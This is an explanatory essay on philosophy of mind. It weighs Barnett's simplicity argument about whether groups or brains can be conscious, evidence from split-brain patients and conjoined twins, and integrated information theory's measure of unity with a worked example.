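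Having only two parts doesn't seem to explain why a pair of people lacks a mind of its own, because larger groups seem to lack one too. Barnett asks us to imagine everyone on Earth in agony while the collection of all these people is in bliss, which seems equally absurd.

The kind of part doesn't seem to explain why a pair of people isn't conscious, since a pair of carrots or a pair of neurons seems no more likely to feel anything. If somebody tells you only that they are thinking of two things, you can't tell whether either thing is conscious, but Barnett thinks you can tell at once that the pair is not.

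Two further explanations are that people cannot be related to each other in the way the parts of a brain are, and that a pair is only a collection, while a conscious being is a structure. Barnett answers both with one thought experiment.

### Two people in place of a brain

After some changes to the laws of nature, scientists shrink you and Barnett to the size of the left and right halves of Paul McCartney's brain. They train each of you to exchange signals with the nerves and with each other just as the matching hemisphere would. Then they replace McCartney's hemispheres with the two of you. Somebody pinches his right arm. Barnett identifies the signal when it reaches the top of the spinal cord and notifies you, and you both stimulate the outgoing nerves. McCartney's head turns towards his arm, he looks irritated, and he says "Stop that!"

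Barnett allows that McCartney might remain conscious throughout, but he finds it absurd that the pair in the skull might be a conscious being. Since the two people now have the relations that the hemispheres had, he concludes that a lack of the right relations does not explain The Datum. He also concludes that a lack of structure does not explain it. If the scientists put you and Barnett in separate rooms, the pair would still exist but the brain-like system would not, so the system is a structure. Yet the system seems to him no more likely than the pair to have experiences.

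The example reproduces less of a brain than it appears to. To respond as a hemisphere does, each person would have to do the work of tens of billions of neurons, so nearly all the organisation would be inside the two people rather than between them. The two people also keep their own minds. If the scientists turned them into hemispheres, they would presumably stop being two conscious people, and it would be much less obvious that the thing they formed felt nothing.

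### From a crowd to a human body

A physicalist can say that a conscious being needs billions of parts of the right kind, related in the right ways and forming a structure. Barnett tests such combinations by imagining the pair turned into a human body in stages.

1. He replaces the pair with several billion people.
2. He has them exchange signals as neurons do, as in Block's nation of China.
3. He turns the collection into a structure by imagining that tiny people have gradually replaced every neuron in a living brain.
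4. He brings back the neurons but scatters them in separate containers, as in Zuboff's story, with radios to keep them in communication. On Mondays the neurons rest and human understudies operate the radios.
5. He considers McCartney's ordinary body through a series of magic goggles. The first pair shows the cells of his skin and the second shows his atoms. The third shows subatomic particles so far apart that he looks like the night sky.

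At each stage, Barnett finds it absurd that the system might be conscious. He thinks that if you could not be the scattered system on Mondays, you could not be it on any other day. The particles seen through the goggles seem to him no more likely to taste french fries than a galaxy is. He concludes that the best explanation of The Datum is that a pair is not simple. On his view, since you are conscious, you must be simple, so you are not your brain.

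But McCartney would not look alive through the strongest goggles either, and nobody infers from this that living things have no parts. Barnett could answer that a biologist who tracked the particles would eventually see how they add up to breathing, but not to a taste. That may be true, but Jackson made the same objection with his story about Mary, and that objection doesn't depend on whether the mind has parts.

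Barnett says that there are ways to avoid his argument's conclusion and that he does not expect "the confident materialist" to find it persuasive. He aims to make a neglected view credible. He accepts that the close match between mental states and brain states gives us some reason to think we are our brains. To show that this reason is too weak, he imagines that everybody knows our heads are full of little men whose states match our mental states just as closely. He doubts that we would then take ourselves to be systems of little men.

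He may be wrong about that. If surgeons found little men in every skull, and patients lost their speech or memories whenever particular men fell ill, many people would reluctantly accept that a person is made of little men.

### One intuition behind several famous arguments

Barnett (2008), in *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind*, argues that our ordinary conception of a conscious being requires it to be simple, but leaves open whether conscious beings really are simple. He thinks this one intuition explains why people deny consciousness to the nation of China, a head full of little men, Putnam's swarm of bees and a brain whose neurons are miles apart. He thinks it also explains why the Chinese room seems unable to understand Chinese, why no interaction among neurons seems to explain experience, and why we can imagine zombies, which are physically just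 like us but lack consciousness.

Putnam thought that a swarm of bees could not feel pain because the individual bees could. Barnett points out that a swarm of dead or mechanical bees seems no more capable of feeling pain. Searle thought that the Chinese room lacked the causal powers of a brain. But a man and a rulebook are also a pair, and Barnett still has the intuition that a pair has no mind of its own when he imagines two people with the powers of brain hemispheres.

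If Barnett is right, some philosophers have relied on evidence they are not entitled to. Block admitted that a brain seems no better suited to having experiences than a crowd of little men. He argued that we can ignore this doubt about brains, because we know that we have brains and have experiences, but have no such reason to ignore it about the little men. Barnett replies that if both doubts come from an intuition that nothing with parts can be conscious, anyone who rejects that intuition because of brains can no longer use it against the little men.

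Barnett also finds a tension in Putnam's views. Putnam held that the material of a system does not matter, and also that nothing made of pain-feeling parts can feel pain. The second principle implies that a system of people feels no pain, however it is organised. If we replace the people with neurons and keep the organisation the same, the first principle implies that the system still feels no pain. A functionalist can escape this result by giving up the second principle, which already looked arbitrary.

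Barnett's explanation works better for crowds than for zombies. We can imagine an electron without experience as easily as a body without it, although electrons are apparently simple. Still, his 2008 paper seriously challenges physicalists who cite the nation of China or the Chinese room as a reason to doubt that machines can have minds. They need another reason, such as Seth's appeal to biology.

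### Other explanations of the pair

Andrew Bailey has proposed two explanations that a physicalist could accept. One is that pairs of people do not exist. There are two people, but they do not make up a further thing that could be conscious or not. In *Why Composition Matters*, Bailey and Brenner (2020) note that the same reply would apply to the nation of China.

It is hard to deny that pairs exist without also denying that people do. If nothing has parts, there are no brains or organisms, so we cannot be either. Bailey and Brenner mention Peter van Inwagen's view that living organisms are the only things with parts. This would allow a physicalist to accept that people exist and deny that pairs do. But the physicalist would also have to deny that computers exist, since they are not organisms, so an emulation could not be a conscious thing with parts. This makes the view hard to accept for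 anyone who hopes to copy a mind.

Bailey also proposes that no conscious thing is part of another conscious thing. This implies that you and your friend do not form a conscious pair, because each of you is conscious. The proposal does not explain why a pair of carrots feels nothing, but it does not need to, because similar facts can have different explanations. Carrots have nothing like a nervous system.

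The proposal has an odd consequence. Suppose a woman loses her left foot and remains conscious. Before the loss, the part of her that excluded the foot had the same particles in the same arrangement as she has afterwards. Under Bailey's rule, that part was not conscious, only because it belonged to a larger conscious being. The philosopher Ted Sider, quoted in Merricks's *Maximality and Consciousness* (2003), compares being conscious to being a rock. A large lump of stone contains many portions exactly like separate rocks, but they are not rocks while they are part of the lump. Whether something is a rock depends on its borders, and Sider thinks consciousness might work the same way. The comparison is coherent but hard to accept, because how we count rocks is partly up to us, whereas whether something is in pain does not seem to be.

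Madden (2015), in *The Naive Topology of the Conscious Subject*, explains our intuitions differently. He argues that we ordinarily expect a conscious being to be joined up rather than simple. Chomanski (2019) takes this to mean roughly that you could travel from any part of the being to any other without crossing its boundary. Two people standing apart fail this test, as do a swarm and a scattered brain.

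In *Consciousness and Topology*, Mills (2020) argues that this requirement cannot explain The Datum. One reason to agree is that if a surgeon stitched your hand to your friend's, the two of you would be joined up, but it would still seem absurd to say that the pair felt a pain of its own. Chomanski considers evidence from illusions. In the rubber-hand illusion, people come to feel that a fake hand is theirs after watching it being stroked in time with their own hidden hand. In bilocation illusions, people seem to be in two places at once. Chomanski provisionally concludes that the evidence favours Barnett, presumably because people who seem to be in two separate places do not experience themselves as joined up.

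Some physicalists reply that only a substance can be conscious, and that a pair of people is not a substance. On one account, a substance has causal powers that do not reduce to those of its parts. Two people may be able to lift a table that neither could lift alone, but their joint power consists only of what each contributes. On another account, no substance has other substances as parts, so two people, who are each substances, cannot together form another. A human body could still be a substance, since on this view its cells and organs are not substances while they belong to it.

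Both accounts distinguish a conscious body from an unconscious pair of people. But the first requires bodies to have powers that do not reduce to those of their particles, which many physicalists would deny. The second lacks a criterion for when many particles become one substance, so we cannot tell whether a silicon machine would count as one.

### How the description affects the answer

Adleberg (2013) argues in *The Thought Experiments are Rigged* that the problem lies in how philosophers describe these cases. The argument relies on a psychological theory that people think of something as conscious only if they first see it as an agent. They tend to see it as an agent when it has eyes or moves without an obvious physical cause. Describing how its parts push one another around gives readers such a cause, so they stop looking for a mind. Any system can be described this way, including a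 conscious human being, so the resulting intuition is weak evidence about whether the system is conscious.

Adleberg's main evidence against Barnett comes from an experiment by Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres. They showed people animations in which groups of separate shapes moved as if pursuing goals. The viewers attributed intentions and desires to whole groups, and counted each group as one character. This counts against Barnett if the viewers thought of each group as having parts, but Adleberg admits that they may have seen it as a single object. People can also attribute a desire to something on a screen without believing that it has experiences.

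Barnett's account also does not explain why a candlestick seems conscious when it dances in a cartoon but not when it stands on a table, since it looks equally simple in both cases. Adleberg can say that only the dancing candlestick looks like an agent.

This account fits the little men and the Chinese room, where we are told how everything works. It fits The Datum less well, because the example of two people pinching their arms includes no description of a mechanism. Adleberg could say that the pair does not act as an agent. But the two people in McCartney's skull do control his behaviour together, and it still seems strange to call that pair conscious.

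A physicalist can explain different cases in different ways. The pair with pinched arms may feel nothing as a pair because almost nothing connects the two people the way the parts of a brain are connected. The crowd that works like a brain is harder to judge, and our reluctance to say it has a mind may come mostly from how the case is described.

Rickabaugh, the dualist who criticised Hasker's theory of an emergent self, argued in 2025 that none of the objections defeats Barnett's argument. He thinks the argument supports belief in an immaterial self or a "bodily soul". He also appeals to psychological research, including studies of whether adults naturally think of mind and body as separate. Such studies could confirm Barnett's 2008 claim about our ordinary conception of a conscious being, but they can't show that the conception is true.

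### Whether one mind can be part of another

Bailey's rule that no conscious thing is part of another needs its own argument. Mørch's draft paper *Why Consciousness Can't Overlap* (2025) offers one, building on work by Gregory Miller. The argument concerns whether two subjects can share some, but not all, of the very same experiences.

1. A subject is either something distinct from its experiences, as Descartes thought, or just a set of experiences had together, as in Hume's bundle.
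2. If subjects are distinct things, two of them could share an experience. But we never find such a thing when we examine our experience. It is extravagant to suppose that one exists, and more so to suppose that two have the same experience.
3. If a subject is a bundle, its experiences must be had together with one another and with no others. Otherwise the bundle is only part of a larger subject.
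4. Suppose one subject consists of experiences A, B and C, and a smaller one consists of A and B alone. The larger subject requires A and B to be had together with C. The smaller one requires them not to be.
5. So two bundles cannot overlap in this way.

Roelofs, who argues that minds can combine into larger minds, rejects step 3. On this view, any experiences had together make up a subject, even if they are part of a larger set of experiences had together. This removes the contradiction, but someone with 20 experiences at once would then contain 2²⁰ − 1 subjects, or more than a million, counting each single experience and the whole set. Roelofs replies that most of these are subjects only in a minimal sense, because they lack the psychological organisation of a person.

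Mørch answers that she can easily conceive of her visual experiences without a separate subject that has only those, but she cannot conceive of a complete bundle of experiences, had together with nothing else, without a subject. This is a reason to prefer her definition but far from a proof. Roelofs could say that a subject which is part of another is easy to overlook because nothing marks it off from the larger subject.

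Mørch's conclusion also falls short of Bailey's rule, because her argument rules out only shared experiences. A nation could have a mind that shares a physical basis with its citizens' minds but none of their experiences, just as your seeing depends on what happens inside your neurons although you do not see it. Mørch treats the nation of China as a case of overlap, but she needs a further premise to rule out its having a mind. Even if she has one, it would not count against an emulation on an ordinary computer unless some part of the computer were already conscious.

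Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins who are joined at the head, may share experiences. Tatiana can see what reaches both of Krista's eyes, and Krista can see what reaches one of Tatiana's. Several philosophers think this suggests that their minds partly overlap. Mørch has to say that each twin has her own experience, exactly like the other's but not the same one. She notes that even defenders of sharing accept that this fits the known facts, so the case does not settle whether the twins share experiences.

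Physicalists who allow overlap face much the same counting problem that Rickabaugh raised for Hasker's theory. If you ignore any one neuron in a global workspace, the rest can still broadcast information, so each slightly smaller workspace might count as another conscious system. The philosopher Jonathan Simon objects that people with more neurons would then contain more minds and so matter more morally. Roelofs and Jeff Sebo reply that a pain might count only once, however many subjects share it. Mørch would prefer each theory to add a rule that only the largest or most complex of the overlapping systems is conscious. Integrated information theory already has a rule of this kind.

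Schwitzgebel is more willing to accept minds within minds. In a 2015 paper that Mørch cites, he argues that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Its hundreds of millions of people constantly exchange information, and its institutions keep records, guard its borders and respond to attacks. A physicalist who thinks consciousness comes from this sort of organisation, whatever the parts are, cannot dismiss the idea merely because the parts are people.

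There are still reasons to doubt that a country is conscious. Its citizens exchange information much more slowly than neurons do, and probably nothing in a country broadcasts information to all its parts as a global workspace would. These reasons concern how the country is organised, and evidence could bear on them. The bare feeling that a conscious country is absurd should carry less weight, because if Barnett is right about where that feeling comes from, physicalists have already set it aside in the case of the brain.

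## What divided brains show about unity

As a last resort for severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins the left and right hemispheres, to stop seizures from spreading. The operation may also turn one mind into two. Psychologists have studied these "split-brain" patients since the 1960s, and they are the hardest case for Bayne's view that we have no good reason to think a human stream of consciousness has ever been divided.

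### Showing something to half a brain

Each hemisphere deals mostly with the opposite side of the body and of what you see. Your right hemisphere receives visual information from the left of the point you are looking at, and it also controls your left hand. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech.

Roger Sperry and his graduate student Michael Gazzaniga used this wiring to give information to one hemisphere at a time. A patient looked at the middle of a screen while a picture flashed to one side, too briefly for the eyes to move towards it. To test touch, they put an object in one of the patient's hands, out of sight.

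Patients could name a picture shown on the right or point to a matching object with the right hand. When the picture was on the left, they said they had seen nothing, yet the left hand could pick out the correct object. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient known as Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" flashed on his left, and had no idea why he had drawn it. Touch gave similar results. In *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), the psychologist Michael Miller says that a patient holding a comb in the left hand cannot name it, but will run it through their hair if asked to use it.

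Joe also saw the word "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other. With his left hand he drew a fire and then a dog on top of it. He never drew the sausage in a bun that the two words together suggest (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018, *Unifying control over the body*).

These results bear directly on the argument that a single thinker must grasp both lemons and plums to compare them. If one shape appears on the left and another on the right, most patients can't tell whether the two are the same, and they do no better than two people who have each seen one shape. They can tell when both shapes are on one side.

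In a further experiment, a digit flashed on Joe's left. He guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down for a higher or lower guess, until he reached the right answer. De Haan and colleagues point out that a single person might have known the digit all along and needed help to say it, even though this looks like a game between two players.

### What still crossed over

Outside the laboratory, the patients behaved normally and said they felt unchanged. Moving the eyes or head lets both hemispheres see the same things, which helps explain this.

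Some information crossed in the laboratory too. Patients could tell whether two tilted lines, one on each side, would meet if extended, and whether two dots flashing on opposite sides looked like one moving dot. Every patient tested could also detect a flash anywhere in view and report where it was, in speech or with either hand. De Haan and colleagues therefore suggest that patients who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they could not tell what was there.

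Yair Pinto and his colleagues studied this systematically in *Split brain* (2017). They ran five experiments over several years with only two patients, DDC and DDV, according to Jarrett's *Looks like we’re going to have to re-write the textbooks* (2017). The patients had to detect shapes and pictures, locate them, judge their orientation, name them or match them. They answered aloud, with the left hand or with the right hand.

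The side on which something appeared often affected how well the patients did. One of them was better at matching pictures to other pictures when they were on his left, and at matching them to words when they were on his right. But how he answered did not affect his performance. Both patients responded well above chance to things on either side, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in speech, even though they could not compare the two sides. Pinto and his colleagues concluded that the operation splits perception without creating two conscious perceivers. On this view, a split-brain patient is a little like someone watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync.

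Neuroskeptic's *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness* quotes split-brain patients' reports that they saw the whole visual field, controlled their whole body and noticed no second agent. But if a second, silent mind had formed, the mind giving these reports might not have noticed it.

A later experiment gives another reason for caution. In *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) showed DDC two shapes for 0.12 seconds and asked him whether they were the same and how sure he was. When the shapes were on opposite sides, he did no better than guessing. Yet he was highly confident on 52% of those trials, compared with 21% when both shapes were on one side, and he said the trials he was failing felt easier.

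Pinto and colleagues suggest that DDC no longer merges the two sides automatically but can still do so through a slower, deliberate process. In a second task, he saw a shape and then, after a pause, a symbol telling him whether to report it. He could combine the two even when they appeared on opposite sides. But his misplaced confidence weakens the part of the 2017 argument that treated high confidence as a sign of conscious perception. It also supports Schwitzgebel's doubts about introspection, because DDC still had the impression of a seamless visual field after losing much of what normally holds it together.

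### Other ways to explain the answers

Volz and colleagues think that two minds could produce the same results if information can get from one hemisphere to the other without the corpus callosum. Deeper connections that the surgery leaves intact may carry rough information about where things are. Each hemisphere may also be able to point with either arm, so that the hemisphere that saw the target controls the answer. The hemispheres may also signal to each other through the body, which researchers call cross-cueing. For example, one hemisphere might learn what the other has seen from a movement of the eyes or face too small for an onlooker to notice.

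Pinto and colleagues reply that patients have little reason to learn such tricks, since they manage well in daily life. They also estimate that a cue carries no more than about one bit of information, enough to choose between two options, and most of the tasks required more.

An older case casts doubt on that estimate. A patient called LB could name any digit from 2 to 9 that flashed on his left. Choosing among eight digits takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. He took longer for larger digits, and he admitted that he counted silently until one number stood out. So patients can transfer more than one bit if they have time, and response times therefore matter. In Pinto's experiments, the patients located targets about equally fast with either hand, which counts against slow cueing. But Volz and colleagues point out that the 2017 paper gave no times for the spoken answers, which control of the arms could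 not explain.

They also cite evidence that the two hemispheres can work separately. In one experiment, split-brain patients searched for a target among other items about twice as fast when the items were spread over both sides as when they were all on one side. People with intact brains were no faster when the items were spread out. In another experiment, patients remembered two different sequences at once, one on each side, which the comparison group could not do.

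The dispute is still open. At a symposium in March 2026, de Haan defended the claim that patients can answer by any means. Miller reported that some newly tested German patients showed no sign of unified control when they did a version of Pinto's task with cameras tracking their eyes. Their summaries appear in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026).

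Surviving fibres do not obviously explain the difference between the two groups. The German patients kept the anterior commissure, a smaller connection between the hemispheres, but DDC lost most of his along with his whole corpus callosum. Time since surgery might explain the difference, because Pinto's patients had lived with divided brains for many years before he tested them.

### A centimetre of fibres

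The new German group includes a man, BT, whose operation stopped early. According to Fernandez, an artery became congested, and the surgeon left about a centimetre of fibres at the back of the corpus callosum. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared him with three patients whose corpus callosum had been cut completely.

The remaining fibres belong to a region that researchers associate with vision, so the team expected BT to combine what he saw on the two sides but not what he felt with his two hands. In one test of touch, an experimenter touched one of a blindfolded patient's fingers, and the patient then indicated either that finger or the matching finger on the other hand. In another, patients named common objects by feel.

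| Patient | Corpus callosum | Time since surgery | Touch located on same hand | Touch located on other hand | Named with right hand | Named with left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | about 1 cm left | 6 to 7 years | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| NR | fully cut | 6 months | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| TJ | fully cut | 34 months | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
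| LJ | fully cut | 26 months | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

BT also compared the numbers of fingers held up on his left and right, getting 9 of 10 correct, and passed every other test. TJ had only one turn at naming an object with her left hand because she insisted she felt nothing there. Yet she could locate touches on that hand well if she answered with the same hand. When she tried to copy patterns with coloured blocks, she could not even arrange four blocks in a square with her right hand, and she blamed her eyesight. She then copied most of the patterns quickly with her left hand.

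The contrast is striking, but some of the numbers are small. Bekir and colleagues count NR's 3 out of 5 with the left hand as a failure, because someone guessing among five objects would do at least that well about 6% of the time. One more correct answer would have matched BT's score, which they count as a success. NR could also copy the block patterns with either hand, perhaps because he had practised similar tasks.

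BT also had much longer to recover than the others. Earlier patients with a similar remnant, tested within six months of surgery, had trouble with some tasks. Bekir and colleagues think BT's brain probably reorganised itself around the surviving fibres, but nobody tested him in the first years after his operation. But time alone is unlikely to be enough, since DDC still cannot match shapes across the midline many years after surgery.

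Brain scans show a similar contrast. Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, scanned six patients at rest, four with a complete cut of the corpus callosum and two with a partial one. The scanner tracked blood flow, and the researchers looked for regions whose activity rose and fell together (Petrova, 2025, *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*). They compared the results with scans of 100 healthy adults. Activity in the two hemispheres was much less coordinated after a complete cut. In both patients with partial cuts, coordination looked almost normal, although BT had lost about 90% of the corpus callosum. A whole corpus callosum has about 200 million fibres, so BT has roughly 20 million left if the fibres are evenly spread.

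Coordinated activity does not prove that the hemispheres are communicating, because a shared stimulus can also produce it, just as two audiences watching the same comedy in different cinemas laugh at the same moments. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026), in *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, showed a film to eight patients, six of them with complete cuts, and found that activity in the two hemispheres became more alike across much of the brain. Some coordination can also survive a complete cut when patients are at rest, and *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* attributes these two-sided networks to deeper routes. The scans of BT are persuasive mainly because he can also do the tasks that the other patients fail.

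His case suggests that integration does not decline in proportion to the number of fibres cut. Bekir and colleagues suspect a threshold below which the brain can no longer reorganise. Whether experience itself would divide at a threshold, as integrated information theory predicts, is a separate question.

### Two brains with a bridge between them

The twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue links their thalami, structures deep in the brain that relay most sensory signals to the cortex. If cutting the main connection between a brain's hemispheres can divide one mind into two, perhaps a connection between two brains can make two minds overlap.

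The evidence about the twins is much thinner than that about split-brain patients. Most of what philosophers know comes from the twins' family, their doctors, journalists and documentary makers. Scientists do not appear to have published controlled experiments on them that used hidden pictures, tracked eye movements and included enough trials to rule out guessing. These precautions matter even more for the twins because they are always together and could learn to read each other's smallest movements.

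A good experiment would show one shape only to Krista and another only to Tatiana, and ask Tatiana whether the shapes matched. If she could tell, information must have crossed between them, though Mørch could still say that each twin had her own experience. The twins show that two living brains can be joined, but their case has so far provided little evidence about whether two minds can share an experience.

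### One mind, two minds or something in between

De Haan and colleagues agree that the evidence does not yet settle how many conscious subjects a split-brain patient is. Philosophers have defended at least four answers, which have different consequences for the claim that a mind cannot be divided.

If the patient still has one mind, the surgery did not divide it, and the claim stands. Some philosophers accept that the patient cannot report or use all their experiences together but think there is still something it is like to have them all together. *phenomenal disunities in the split brain* attributes this position to Bayne and Chalmers, among others. The position extends their caution about Sperling's letters, which people may have seen as one grid even though they could not report them all. But it creates a difficulty for the argument about comparing two fruits. If one subject sees both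 shapes and still can't say whether they match, comparing things takes more than a single subject.

Volz and colleagues favour two streams of consciousness. They find it hard to believe that the right hemisphere could match pictures to words, remember them and guide the left hand without any consciousness of its own. The Brains Blog's *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* gives an analogy. Suppose you send someone a series of messages, and each reply shows an understanding of the latest message but never of how it relates to the earlier ones. You might conclude that a different person was answering each time.

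If this is right, a surgeon can start with one conscious person and end with two conscious subjects. Someone who thinks minds are indivisible can say that the original mind continued in one hemisphere and a new mind began in the other, or that the original ended and two new ones replaced it. De Haan and colleagues also mention the possibility that both hemispheres were conscious all along and the operation only separated them. In that case, every ordinary person either contains two smaller conscious subjects or is two subjects without knowing it. Both options are awkward for anyone who believes in a single, simple self.

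Bayne has also proposed that there is one stream of consciousness, which switches between the hemispheres as attention shifts. The stream depends on the left hemisphere when the patient speaks, and may depend on the right when the left hand responds, so the mind is not divided at any moment. The proposal fits experiments in which patients saw a face made from the halves of two different faces and responded to one half or the other, depending on the task. It fits less well with patients who search both sides at once or remember two sequences. Bayne can say that one hemisphere does its share of the work unconsciously, since healthy brains also do many things unconsciously at the same time. This explanation is harder to accept the more intelligent the work is.

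Others think the mind becomes partly unified. On Michael Lockwood's view, as de Haan and colleagues describe it, a split brain has more than one subject, and the subjects share some of their experiences. Suppose the patient has a headache while seeing a circle on the left and a square on the right. The headache might be experienced together with each shape, although the two shapes are never experienced together. Hurley described this pattern, which would be a counterexample to Bayne's thesis that one conscious state always includes all the others. It would also be the most damaging result for the claim that minds cannot be divided, because being one mind would become a matter of degree. Thomas Nagel went further in 1971 and doubted that such a patient has any whole number of minds.

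Behaviour alone may never show whether a divided brain has one partly unified mind or two separate subjects. Partial unity seems to fit the behaviour best, since some information crosses between the hemispheres and some does not. But two separate subjects could also exchange some information without sharing any experience, as people do on the telephone.

De Haan and colleagues suggest a test that might do more to distinguish one mind from two. A patient would choose freely among four options and show each choice by imagining something, while a scanner reads the answer from each hemisphere separately. Two independent choosers picking at random would agree on one trial in four, and would agree ten times in a row only about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576). If the hemispheres regularly made different choices, it would be hard to argue that one person made them all. Agreement would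 be less informative, because two hemispheres with the same history might have the same preferences, and cues or connections deeper in the brain might coordinate them.

### A soul that cannot combine its own thoughts

A dualist can accept every experimental result described so far. One dualist reply is that the patient has a single simple soul, meaning one without parts, which sees the circle and the square at the same time but cannot combine them. The soul depends on the brain to combine information, and the surgeon has damaged the brain. This reply is consistent because, as Shrader suggested, a thing without parts might still have several experiences that it does not have together.

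But the reply weakens the reason for believing in a simple soul. The argument about lemons and plums was that the thinker must have no parts because we can compare things. If split-brain patients have such a thinker and still cannot make the comparison, something else must explain why the rest of us can. The experiments suggest that the connection between the hemispheres explains it, and in BT's case a centimetre of that connection was enough.

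Dualists can also reply that the right hemisphere works without any experience, or that a second soul begins when the brain divides. The second reply fits fairly naturally with Hasker's theory that brains generate selves. Together, the dualist replies can fit any experimental result. If the hemispheres act as one, dualists can say there is one soul, and if they act independently, dualists can say there are two souls, one soul with two streams, or one soul beside an unconscious hemisphere. Split-brain research can't refute a dualist who is willing to use any of these replies, but such a dualist also can't count Pinto's findings as support.

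To make the theory testable, a dualist has to say in advance what a single soul can't do. Egnor comes closer to this than most. He accepts that cutting the brain divides perception but holds that reason and free will are immaterial and stay whole. Judging whether two shapes match takes only very simple reasoning, yet patients fail at it even when they can identify each shape. Egnor could answer that reason is intact but never receives the two perceptions together. The experiment on free choices would be harder for him to explain if a patient's two hemispheres kept making different choices at the same moment, each without any sign of the other's decision. He would then have to say that one undivided will was making both choices without knowing it.

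## Integrated information: a theory that tries to measure unity

Tononi's integrated information theory starts from an idea that dualists also hold, that a mind is one irreducible whole. It also implies that a computer could simulate a brain perfectly without having the brain's experiences. But Tononi and his colleagues think the unity of consciousness is a physical property that we could in principle measure. If they are right, the objector reaches a correct conclusion about ordinary computers for the wrong reason.

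### Starting from experience

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start from features that they think every possible experience has, whereas most scientific theories of consciousness start from the brain. They take as axioms that any experience exists for the one who has it, is specific, unified and definite, and has a structure.

The axiom of integration is that an experience is a whole that does not reduce to separate experiences. When you wake up and see your bedroom, you don't see the left side separately from the right. The axiom of exclusion is that an experience has definite borders. Your experience of the bedroom contains the whole scene in front of you, but not the wall behind your head.

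Albantakis and colleagues think that nobody can coherently deny integration. They argue that anyone who tries to imagine an experience that isn't unified ends up imagining two unified experiences. But they overlook the partly unified experience that Hurley described. Exclusion is also less obvious than it looks. Your experience may well have definite contents, but there could still be a smaller subject inside you that sees only the left half of the room. Roelofs believes in such subjects, and introspection could hardly rule them out.

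The theory then turns each axiom into a requirement on physical things. Albantakis and colleagues hold that to exist physically is to have cause–effect power, the power to affect things and be affected by them. A conscious thing must have this power over itself, as a whole, and with definite borders. They present this step as a good explanation, not a proof, so someone could accept all the axioms and still reject the requirements.

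According to the theory, an experience has a structure, so the mind is not simple in the technical sense of having no parts. The unity of a conscious thing is how much its parts do together that they could not do separately.

### A worked example with two units

To measure this unity, a researcher describes a system as a set of on-or-off units, which might stand for neurons or transistors. The researcher works out how the system's present state constrains its previous and next states, then cuts connections between the units and calculates how much of that constraint disappears. A system counts as unified only to the extent that even the least damaging cut reduces that constraint.

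The theory's mathematics has changed several times. The example below uses the revised measure from *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025), as Tanabe applies it in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026).

Suppose units A and B are both on. At each step, each unit has a 75% chance of correctly copying the other's last state.

The probability that both will be on at the next step is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. If the starting state were random, it would be 0.25. The present state therefore makes this outcome more than twice as likely.

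Next, cut both connections, so that each unit receives a coin toss in place of the other's signal. The probability that both will be on falls to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The formula for the loss is

p × log₂(p / p_cut),

where p is the probability before the cut and p_cut the probability after it. This gives

0.5625 × log₂(0.5625 / 0.25) = 0.658.

Cutting only the connection from A to B does less damage. A still copies B correctly 75% of the time, so the probability falls to 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 and the loss is 0.329. To compare cuts fairly, the theory divides each loss by the number of connections that the cut could sever. The one-way cut scores 0.329 / 1 and the two-way cut scores 0.658 / 2, so they tie at 0.329. The theory breaks the tie by using the larger undivided loss, 0.658.

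The same calculation for the previous state gives the same answer, because the two units are symmetrical. The revised measure also sets a ceiling of −log₂ p, which here is 0.830. The smallest of these numbers is the system's integrated information, so the pair has a phi of 0.658 "ibits", or intrinsic bits.

Now rewire the units so that each copies itself instead of the other.

| Wiring | Chance both stay on | Chance after cutting A from B | Phi |
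|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit copies the other | 0.5625 | 0.25 | 0.658 |
| Each unit copies itself | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0 |

The self-copying units are just as likely to stay on, but cutting them apart changes nothing. They are two separate things that happen to sit side by side, like the couple who each pinch their own arm.

Tanabe uses a similar comparison with three units to show that predicting what a system will do next is not enough to work out its phi. One network is a ring in which each unit copies its neighbour. In the other, two units copy each other and the third copies itself. When all three units are on, both networks have the same probability of entering each possible next state. Yet the ring has a phi of 0.494 and the other network, taken as a whole, has 0. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know the wiring or put the units into other states and observe the result. Measuring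 a brain's unity would therefore require more than a recording of its activity.

### Which set of units is the subject

Many overlapping sets of units can have a phi above zero. Exclusion requires the researcher to compare them all and keep only the set with the highest phi, which the theory calls a complex. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with three units, A, B and C. Unit A alone has a phi of 0.04, A and B together have 0.17, and all three have 0.13. So A and B form a complex, and the set of all three is not a subject.

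This rule gives a physicalist an answer to Barnett's question about why a pair of people has no mind of its own, without requiring conscious beings to be simple. The connections inside each person's brain are far denser than any between the two people, so the pair presumably scores lower than either brain and therefore isn't conscious under the rule.

The number used to identify complexes is called system phi. A separate number, often called big Phi, is meant to measure how much consciousness a complex has. To calculate it, the researcher repeats the analysis for every subset of units in the complex, then adds up the scores of the subsets and of the overlaps between their causes and effects. The pattern of these subsets and overlaps is supposed to determine what the experience is like. On this theory, somebody who knew the whole pattern for Mary's brain would have a full physical account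 of her seeing red, but that would not settle Jackson's question of whether Mary could learn from the account what red looks like.

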